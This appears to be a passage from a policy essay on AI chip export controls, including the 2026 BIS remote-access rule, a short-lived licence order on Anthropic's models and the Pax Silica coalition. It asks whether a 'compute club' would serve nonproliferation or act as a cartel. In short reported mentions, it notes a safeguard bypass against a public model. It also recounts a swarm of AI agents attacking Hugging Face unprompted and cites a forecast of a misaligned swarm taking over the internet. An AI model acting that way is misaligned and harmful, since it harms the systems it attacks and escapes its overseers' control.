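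BIS released a rule against the practice on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre in the world that it knows provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A restricted company cannot gain an exemption by accepting inspections, as a buyer of reactors might. The only option is a licence, and BIS considers applications case by case.

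TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

TechCrunch gives a figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. Both numbers are small compared with the 500,000 chips a year in the Emirati deal. The law firm WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order, without a licence.

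Suppose a Norwegian data centre orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the supplier needs a licence. The requirement applies to chips going to the data centre, so it appears to cover the whole order and not only the developer's share. If the developer rented 700 chips, their combined TPP would be about 11.1 million and the supplier would not need a licence.

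The developer could not get around the limit by renting 400 chips in Norway and 400 in Sweden if the two sites worked as one. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads, and 800 chips come to 12.6 million. The developer also could not have a European company rent the chips on its behalf. The limit still applies when a customer with no Chinese owner trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

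A smaller centre may need a licence under an older control. BIS now maintains that its existing rules have always covered chips sent to a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing capacity. On that reading, a centre with 500 H100s that rents 300 to a Chinese developer falls within the controls, even though it is well below 12 million TPP. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that BIS has told companies that read the older rule more narrowly to report their own violations.

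The obligations continue after delivery. If the Norwegian centre first serves only European customers and then takes on the Chinese developer two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. The operator itself must then get a licence. Centres that were already serving such customers at this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, to get a licence if they want to continue. American operators abroad must also comply.

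Suppliers must obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who they are and who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The main exemption covers systems that only rank or recommend existing products and content, such as those used by online shops, but the supplier must report that use to BIS.

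It is unclear how much of this would survive in court. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 export-control statute, which lets BIS regulate the export of chips, also lets it regulate a foreign company's rental service. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, but Congress has not passed the bill.

**Licences by destination.** The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to be places through which chips reach forbidden buyers. When it reviews an application, it weighs how effective the country's own export controls are and how far its government cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Commerce Department can add countries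 to the list, and has mentioned import restrictions as a possible response to governments that tolerate evasion.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports monthly on the parties, the quantity of chips, their TPP and their destination. An American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor building a similar centre there has to apply for one. The exemption does not apply to the 12 million TPP limit, so the American company would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer.

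Holland & Knight says that exports to the United Arab Emirates now also need licences, except for transactions among approved companies. Other law firms mention only the five countries. Since BIS had already extended its chip controls to the Emirates in 2023, the firms may just be describing an older requirement differently.

**Licences by designer.** A Chinese company might also design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it. To prevent this, BIS presumes any logic chip from an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip until someone shows otherwise. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and the packaging companies that assemble finished chips. The November rule removed two ways of overcoming the presumption when the designer comes from a country of concern or one of the five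 new licence destinations.

A foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to ship a controlled data-centre chip anywhere in the world unless the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized". Designers can qualify as authorised if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country that belongs to either of two groups BIS treats as partners. Others need individual approval. Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli start-up that uses TSMC to make an AI processor may face a delay, according to Holland & Knight, even if no Chinese company is involved.

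### From chips to models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export licensing to finished AI models. It required the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its most advanced models, Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable was a public version with stronger safeguards. Amazon had told officials of a way around those safeguards, which the officials believed would give Fable's users Mythos's abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

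*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement altogether. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reinstate the requirement.

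The order lasted less than three weeks, but it used export control in a new way. When a foreign customer queries a model in an American data centre, the customer receives an answer but the weights stay where they are. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody has settled whether this counts as an export. The November rule raises much the same question about rented chips. BIS also no longer has a general control on model weights, because it withdrew the one in the Diffusion Rule along with the country tiers.

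OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, faced no licence requirement that month but limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### What the partners have agreed

American controls on chipmaking tools depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential machines. In 2023 both governments introduced licensing for advanced tools. The Dutch rules went beyond an existing ban on exporting EUV machines to China. That October, BIS added equipment for certain chips below 16 nanometres to its own controls, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch rules, according to Mondaq. The three countries therefore had similar control lists under separate national laws.

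In September 2024 the United States created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls, so that exporters can send them certain sensitive items without applying each time. The arrangement is reciprocal in a limited sense, because governments that adopt the controls get easier trade, which gives them a reason to do so. BIS decides which countries qualify.

The three governments still disagree about older equipment. The MATCH Act would further restrict sales to China of ASML's immersion machines and the servicing of machines already there. Congress was adding it to its annual defence bill in December 2026. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose the act, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). If the suppliers had agreed on a common list, the Dutch could have blocked the change in committee instead of lobbying against a bill in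 another country's legislature.

Pax Silica covers far more of the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. The United States launched it on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. The founders pledged to pursue joint investments and protect sensitive technology from undue access or control by "countries of concern", which they did not name. The US State Department said the partnership was "not about isolating others", according to ANI's *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI* (2025).

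The coalition grew quickly, reaching 21 participants by late June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Its list included India, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, but not Taiwan, which is also outside Wassenaar. Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who leads the initiative, said at the time that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". One project he announced would speed trusted partners' goods through Panama. This emphasis on easing trade clearly distinguishes the coalition from COCOM.

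Ten of the participants came closer to the language of export control on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the full text, which refers to AI as "super intelligence". The signatories define the technologies they want to protect and call the task "a shared endeavor".

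Their definition counts a technology as sensitive if acquiring it would give hostile actors "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage" or "undue economic leverage over the participants". The first is a nonproliferation test, familiar from nuclear export controls. The second could apply to a competitor that posed no military danger but had come to dominate something the participants needed. The definition also covers unauthorised transfers that threaten the participants' "economic and national security", a phrase broad enough to serve either nonproliferation or economic protection.

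News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. On 1 December the South Korean broadcaster SBS still said that ten countries had taken part in the declaration. That count may refer only to the original ceremony, but it gives no sign that the Europeans had joined. Without the Dutch, the declaration lacks the only government with authority over exports of EUV machines.

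The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience. Officials at the San Francisco meeting were still discussing what the groups could deliver in six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The security and resilience group could perhaps take up export licensing, but the declaration does not commit it to do so.

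Singapore's position shows how little the declaration constrains the United States. Singapore signed on a Sunday, and the next day BIS released the rule that treats it as a diversion risk and requires licences for chips going there. Israel also signed, and the same rule prevented its chip designers from qualifying as authorised.

### Compared with the four clubs

The closest thing to a common control list is the overlap among American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools, and the dispute over immersion lithography machines shows the limits of that overlap. The United States sets the thresholds for AI chips. The San Francisco signatories share a definition of sensitive technology, but a licensing officer could not use it to decide whether a particular processor needs a licence. That decision requires a control-list entry with numerical limits, like those in the missile regime.

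There is no common licensing policy. BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026 by changing its own policy through its own procedure. In COCOM, the United States would have needed every other member's consent for the most sensitive sales. Pax Silica was a month old by then, and its founders had endorsed "policy coordination" in general terms, but this gave Japan and South Korea no say in the decision.

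The declaration also includes no duty to share refusals. Suppliers send the monthly reports under the November rule to BIS, and other governments have no right to see them. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States report refusals to one another through Wassenaar, but only for items on Wassenaar's list. Officials may well share more information in private, as COCOM's members did.

There is also no rule against undercutting, although American law partly serves that purpose for chips. If BIS refuses a licence for an Nvidia processor, a Chinese buyer cannot order an equivalent from a Taiwanese foundry instead, because the foundry uses American technology and needs a licence as well. BIS can enforce this without Taiwan's agreement. It has less power over a machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands, which is presumably why Congress is considering the MATCH Act, and even less over Huawei.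 But if the United States decides to sell a chip that its partners would rather withhold, they have no rule to invoke against it.

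## The case that a compute club would be nonproliferation

People who want a formal compute club mostly borrow its design from nuclear control. They hold that advanced AI could do enormous harm whoever has it, and that the few states able to limit its spread should do so together. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, appeals to common interest: if lax rules in one country can lead to a global catastrophe, "all states have an interest in avoiding a race to the bottom". The argument has four premises:

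1. Advanced AI can help people cause mass harm, or can escape its developers' control.
2. The capability of an AI system depends largely on compute.
3. Governments can control compute at a few points in the supply chain.
4. Each new holder of advanced AI adds to the risk.

If all four are true, the states that hold the technology should agree to restrict its supply, whether or not they profit from doing so.

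Evidence of the danger was thin in 2024. O'Keefe cited an exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which people planning a simulated biological attack asked language models for help and got answers that were inconsistent, inaccurate or easy to find online. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic told the Commerce Department that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon, although critical errors still limited its usefulness. Then, in a documented attack in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months,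 though many people would dispute that forecast.

The link between capability and compute rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and that a further 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. He also strengthens the case that governments can control compute by pointing out that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 worldwide.

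The number of developers of advanced AI might matter because each one adds some risk. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5 per cent with five developers (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 18 per cent with twenty. The real probabilities are unknown, and a careless newcomer would add more risk than a careful one. But developers already inside the club add risk too. OpenAI is an American company, so no export control would have stopped its agents from attacking Hugging Face. The argument therefore supports limits on members as well as on outsiders, and the main proposals differ greatly in how far they go.

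### What members would have to do

Hendrycks and colleagues ask relatively little of the members. Besides tracking chips, governments would report suspicious shipments to allies and verify that owners had scrapped their obsolete hardware. They would also protect model weights from theft and encourage AI companies to screen out malicious users, much as DNA synthesis firms refuse orders for known pathogens. The suppliers would lose few sales, since terrorist groups and small pariah states would not have bought many chips anyway.

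Their plan lets the great powers build AI but restrains them with the threat of sabotage. A state that saw a rival about to achieve AI dominance could disable the rival's project with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, a strike on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The plan would deter China in this way, but treat it as a partner in keeping chips from terrorists rather than as a target of the nonproliferation controls.

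Belfield would make access to chips depend on inspection, as access to reactors does. If Brazil wanted state-of-the-art chips, for example, it would first regulate its own frontier developers. They might have to assess risks before a large training run, secure their models and pass safety tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that Brazil was applying these rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, suppliers could then export to Brazil, but not to states without a certified regime. A registry would list each chip, and auditors would make random checks on where the chips had gone.

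This comes closest to the nuclear suppliers' bargain, because a buyer knows what it has to do to qualify. Belfield also sketches a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. So Brazil, if certified, might get its chips and still be outside the group that builds the most capable systems.

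Members of O'Keefe's proposed club would commit to regulating dangerous AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer countries, and keeping non-members from acquiring high-risk systems. The benefits might be subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash, and would partly compensate countries for accepting the restrictions. O'Keefe admits that sharing them is risky, since a country could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

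O'Keefe expects the club to look at first like a new COCOM, built around the United States and its democratic allies. As it became more important, members might want procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". He leaves open whether only democracies could join. This matters because a club open to any compliant state resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while one that excludes China because of its political system resembles COCOM.

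The most demanding proposals would restrict the club's members as well as outsiders. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent anyone from training a model above an agreed threshold. Some chips would count their own operations and stop at a fixed number. Governments would keep a global register of chips, license exports and set production quotas. OPEC also uses production quotas, and they could raise chip prices whatever their purpose. But unlike OPEC's members, who still burn oil themselves, states that joined this regime would give up the dangerous models they were keeping from others.

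The United States and China could also lead such a regime together. They would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain dangerous research until development could continue safely, while the public kept the AI applications it already has. Because neither government trusts the other, each would need a way to track the other's chips and verify how they were used. The leading challenger would help write the rules, but other countries would still have to live with what the two strongest powers had written, as most of the world does under the NPT.

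### Terrorists and rival powers

These sources all discuss keeping chips out of dangerous hands, but they differ on whose hands those are. Denying chips to terrorists and reckless states fits the traditional aim of nonproliferation, while denying them to a rival great power is closer to what COCOM did. Anthropic's public statements give priority to denying them to a rival great power.

In its 2025 submission, Anthropic supported the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule as "essential to winning strategic competition with China". The company argued mostly for preserving the American lead in compute, and mentioned biological and cyber misuse mainly as a reason to keep the technology from adversaries. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the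 United States.

Amodei has kept the same order of priorities. According to the Brazilian news report *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he wrote in July 2026 that chip restrictions were the most direct way to stop authoritarian governments from using AI for military superiority or repression, and that the misuse of powerful models for cyber or biological attacks was a secondary concern. He came closest to proposing a club in another essay that summer, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them.

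Amodei's September essay is mainly about slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks governments in it not to sell advanced chips to China and to crack down on smuggling, and he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports restrictions on chipmaking equipment. In November, Amodei (2026) summed up his international policy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

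If American developers are a year ahead of Chinese ones, they can spend up to a year on safety without falling behind, but if they are level, any pause puts them behind. Chip controls lengthen the pause that democracies can take before they lose their lead. On this reasoning, Amodei was right when he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that his worries about a race and his support for controls "aren't really opposed".

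But the argument only works if a Chinese lead would be much more dangerous than an American one. Amodei, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026), gives two reasons to think so. He predicts that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they would let China dominate democracies militarily. If the problem were only recklessness, China could in principle earn access to chips by accepting inspections, as Brazil would under Belfield's plan. But inspections would not reduce the military danger, because the better China's laboratories worked, the more reason there would be to deny them chips.

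Amodei also blurred this distinction at Davos in January 2026. Arguing against chip sales to China, he asked whether the United States would sell nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). The nuclear regime is meant to stop states like North Korea, but China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

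Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought that an American advantage was about to become permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that any state that bids for AI dominance invites sabotage. Two of the best-known arguments for restricting chips therefore support opposite advice about China. Amodei wants the largest possible lead, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect a large enough lead to provoke an attack.

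### How far chips resemble uranium

The comparison with uranium is weakest on the premise that capability, and therefore harm, depends on compute. Physics sets a rough minimum for the material in a bomb, which better programming cannot lower, and the IAEA plans its inspections around 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. But the compute needed for an AI model of a given ability falls by about half every eight months, according to the research that Egan cites.

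A Chinese company can currently rent about 760 H100s in one foreign data centre before the supplier reaches the American limit. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, a common assumption for large training runs, those chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and need over two years to train GPT-4 as OpenAI trained it. If the compute needed to train a model of the same ability halves every eight months, it would fall to one sixty-fourth after four years, and the same 760 chips could do the job in about 12 days. The same arithmetic would apply to a model that was dangerous by 2026 standards, which GPT-4 is not.

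Published models are a bigger problem for the comparison. Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied by anyone once a developer releases them, and running a model takes far less compute than training it. Safeguards are also hard to apply to a model that anyone can download and alter, as Amodei wrote in July, although he added that Anthropic had never proposed banning open-weight models. Even if a club kept chips from every reckless state, one of its own companies could still publish a dangerous model.

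Developers can also catch up by distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Amodei accepts that distillation lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would normally allow, and so partly evade the chip controls. He wants governments to suppress it on an industrial scale.

Chip controls may make little difference to whether terrorists can train frontier models. Belfield expects the largest training runs to require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which no terrorist group could raise. Such a group would more likely download a published model, steal one or misuse a commercial service. Protecting model weights and screening users would do more to stop it than licensing chip exports. The controls most affect states and large companies that want to train their own models, and most of these are not the "rogue actors" in the nonproliferation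 argument.

Proponents have a good reply to the efficiency objection. After DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at lower cost, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become "even more existentially important". A better training method helps whoever learns it, and a developer with ten times the chips can still do ten times as much with it, so efficiency gains need not shrink a leader's advantage over a rival.

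They do limit how long a club can keep a particular capability from everyone else. Suppose a member trains the first model that can design a dangerous pathogen, and an outsider has only 1/R of the compute it took. If the outsider's compute stays the same and the requirement halves every eight months, then

delay = 8 months × log₂ R

An outsider with a tenth of the compute would catch up in about 27 months, and one with a hundredth in about 53, or sooner if it also acquired more chips. Members could use that time to build defences, and Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for doing so. Whether two or four years would be enough depends on the threat. Companies can fix known software flaws fairly quickly, but protecting a population against a new pathogen could take much longer.

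Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed threshold will become outdated. They would have an expert panel revise it regularly, using standard capability tests to measure how much less compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. This would keep the threshold tied to the danger, but each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the controls. Belfield concedes more, saying his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling failed, or if algorithms and methods of training across scattered sites improved greatly.

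A compute club would also need to check what buyers do with their chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical methods for doing this. Cloud companies already keep billing records that could reveal large training runs, and software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who are trying to hide what they are doing. The tools that a treaty would most need, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such tools would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, so they would be in place by late 2031 at the earliest. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on them.

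Nuclear inspectors did not have perfect tools either, and Ansari thinks it would be enough if tampering left visible traces. But the inspected trade that Belfield describes needs at least that. Without it, suppliers have to judge a buyer largely by its nationality and connections, as BIS does now.

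## The case that it would be a cartel against challengers

A supplier group that judges buyers by nationality shuts out careful developers along with reckless ones, and critics think that is its purpose. In their view, the leading states control the chips every competitor needs and use the risk of catastrophe as a respectable reason to withhold them. The critics could be right even if officials are sincere, because American officials who fear what China would do with advanced AI may still write the same rules they would if they feared only Chinese competition.

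### What holds a cartel together

Sellers in an industry would earn most if they acted as a single monopolist. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, asked what prevents them. Any member that can secretly break the agreement earns more by doing so, which means that a cartel has to be able to catch cheats. Suppose a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each secret discount. If a seller gives discounts to 100 customers, the chance that the rival hears of at least one is

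1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

and with 1,000 customers discovery is almost certain. Stigler thought a cartel could best prevent cheating by fixing each seller's market share, or almost as well by assigning every buyer to one seller.

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed the evidence on real cartels. These have to agree on terms, deter cheating and keep out new producers. Having few sellers helps with the first two. In the simplest model, *n* equal sellers share a monopoly profit Π each year. A cheat takes the whole profit once, after which the cartel collapses and the extra profit disappears. If members value next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, and expect to go on trading indefinitely, loyalty pays when

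Π/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

In a club of four, each member would have to value next year's profit at no less than 75 per cent of this year's, and in a club of 42, the size of the Wassenaar Arrangement, that minimum would be about 98 per cent.

Cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and some survive for decades. In the case studies that Levenstein and Suslow examined, new producers were the main cause of just over a third of the breakdowns, bargaining problems of about a quarter, and cheating of fewer than a tenth. Members of successful cartels mostly prevented cheating by monitoring one another. Citric acid producers in the 1990s shared monthly sales figures, and a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less.

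### Chips against the theory

AI chips easily meet the first condition, since one company makes every EUV machine and three make the high-bandwidth memory. But suppliers at different steps don't compete with one another. A buyer refused an EUV machine cannot use Korean memory instead, so where a step has no substitute, one government can block the buyer without any agreement. The classic cartel problem of cheating arises between suppliers at the same step, such as South Korean and American memory producers.

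Sales are also fairly visible. Stigler expected collusion to work worst against large buyers, who are worth a secret discount, and AI chips go mostly to large buyers. But a government that secretly approved the sale of 100,000 chips would have trouble hiding them because they need so much space and power, though small consignments are much easier to hide.

The chip-making states have an unusual advantage in keeping out new producers, because they can license the machines a new producer would need, but they can't remove the threat altogether. When BIS published its rule on rented chips in November 2026, shares in SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent as investors bet on more demand for Chinese alternatives, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Levenstein and Suslow find that entry becomes more likely the longer a cartel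 lasts, since outsiders have more time to respond.

A cartel can also discourage new competitors by selling them a limited amount. Yao Xu and Li Chenyao interpret the decision to allow some H200 sales to China this way in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). They argue that a complete cut-off might speed up the development of domestic substitutes, whereas limits on volume and performance could keep Chinese competitors in a "long-term follower position". Selling even limited amounts would be odd if the chips were as dangerous as bomb material, although nuclear suppliers have also offered reactor fuel to discourage buyers from enriching their own uranium. Beijing has restricted H200 imports to protect its chipmakers, according to Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security*, an analysis for a consultancy.

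Few private cartels could punish a member as heavily as BIS can punish a company that violates export controls. In February 2026, BIS reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, over unlicensed exports to China. Mariani calls it the second-largest in the bureau's history.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also profit from harming its competitors without agreeing on a price with anyone. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman consider a dominant firm that raises smaller firms' production costs, for example by persuading their best suppliers to boycott them. The smaller firms cut output, so the dominant firm can take their customers or charge more even if none of them closes. Unlike in a price war, the dominant firm doesn't necessarily lose money in the short run.

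*Exclusion and Antitrust*, an article in a journal of the American Enterprise Institute, gives an example similar to the denial of chips. In 1914 the aluminium company Alcoa allegedly paid electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers. Alcoa took no electricity under these contracts, so if the allegation is true, it paid only to keep power from its rivals.

Salop and Scheffman also work out when such conduct pays. At unchanged output, the price that a dominant firm can charge rises by

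rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

where σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly total demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. The firm gains if this rise exceeds any increase in its own average cost.

Suppose that American developers together act as a dominant firm with 60 per cent of the world market in AI services, and that the elasticities of market demand and rivals' supply both equal 1. If controls add $10 to rivals' cost of serving each customer, the Americans can charge about $2.86 more. With 90 per cent of the market they could charge only about $0.91 more, because such small rivals have little effect on the price. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a leader far ahead of its competitors could raise today's prices only slightly by hurting them, and would do so mainly to stop them growing.

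Investors expected the November rule to hurt Chinese developers. Shares in two of them, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell by up to 6.5 and 6.8 per cent after the rule came out, The Business Times reports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. A cartel would want to harm competitors, but any effective nonproliferation measure aimed at China would also harm them.

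### What governments can do that companies cannot

If Nvidia, AMD and Google privately agreed which AI developers to supply, competition authorities in several countries could prosecute them. Stigler calls dividing up buyers "an obvious and easily detectible violation" of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. But a government can order the same companies to refuse the same buyers, and they must then comply. Governments that act together are even better protected from competition law. When an American trade union sued OPEC for fixing prices, a federal appeals court declined in 1981 to judge the acts of foreign states.

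Private cartels have often looked to governments for help. Levenstein and Suslow describe American salt producers who sought favourable regulation, potash producers who sought export tariffs, and citric acid producers who sought duties on cheap imports. From 1933 to 1935, the US government let industries write about 700 "codes of fair competition" that in effect exempted them from competition law, in exchange for higher wages and other rights for employees. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme, but steel companies apparently kept cooperating.

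Governments can also demand information that a company could not. Stigler thought a cartel ultimately had to learn from buyers what they had paid, and that even inspecting sellers' accounts gave limited assurance. BIS can require a data centre abroad to disclose its customers as a condition of getting chips. A private cartel making the same demand would risk the data centre complaining to the authorities.

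Outsiders have little legal remedy against governments. GATT, the main treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids members to ban or cap exports, or to favour one member over another. But Article XXI lets a state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security, in circumstances that include trade in arms or fissionable material and an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each state judges this for itself. The US Trade Representative's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2022), submitted in a dispute over goods from Hong Kong, argues that WTO members "have not agreed to subject the exercise of this right to legal review". The WTO panel disagreed. The United States appealed to an appellate body that had no members, because the United States had blocked new appointments, and the ruling never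 took effect.

China filed its complaint against the American chip rules on 12 December 2022 by requesting consultations. It claimed that the controls, which Washington justified on national security grounds, violated several provisions of GATT and other trade agreements (Jaffe 2026). USTR's public record of the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, still listed it as pending in January 2026 and showed no panel proceedings, only two American replies from February 2023. One answered Taiwan, which had asked to join the consultations and cited its 26 per cent share of world semiconductor revenue. In that reply, USTR repeated its position that the WTO cannot review questions of national security.

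The practical remedy is therefore retaliation, which is open mainly to large states. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licenses for seven categories of rare earths, and Mariani considers this requirement an effective counter to the chip controls as well. Most countries have no comparable export to withhold.

### Who makes the charge

Chinese officials make this case most often, though they usually speak of blocs and suppression rather than cartels. After ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The next day, her colleague Guo Jiakun said the new American chip rule was "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries".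 He also called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to India TV's *China calls new US semiconductor restrictions 'economic coercion' ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

*China's blueprint for global AI governance*, from the Communist Party's People's Daily Online, says that exclusive blocs and export controls hold back developing countries as well as China and create an "intelligence divide". Chinese officials also reject the premise that would justify a club. When Amodei and others called for slower AI development in September, Guo warned against "spreading threat narratives", according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

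China has an obvious interest in this argument, and it controls its own exports when that suits it. But its officials can find some support in the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories promise coordinated action against "non-market policies and practices" and seek a "level playing field", according to VOA (2026). These are complaints about unfair competition, which would be out of place in nuclear suppliers' guidelines.

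Washington may also have considered something like exclusive dealing, in which a supplier discourages its customers from using a competitor. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) describes reports of a planned American letter to countries that had signed a US statement on AI. The letter would warn them not to join initiatives with requirements incompatible with Washington's. A month earlier, 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a Chinese-backed AI organisation.

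Some of America's friends have objected too. The Diffusion Rule would have put about 120 countries under caps, by Mariani's count, including several members of the European Union. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes", although the company was defending its own sales.

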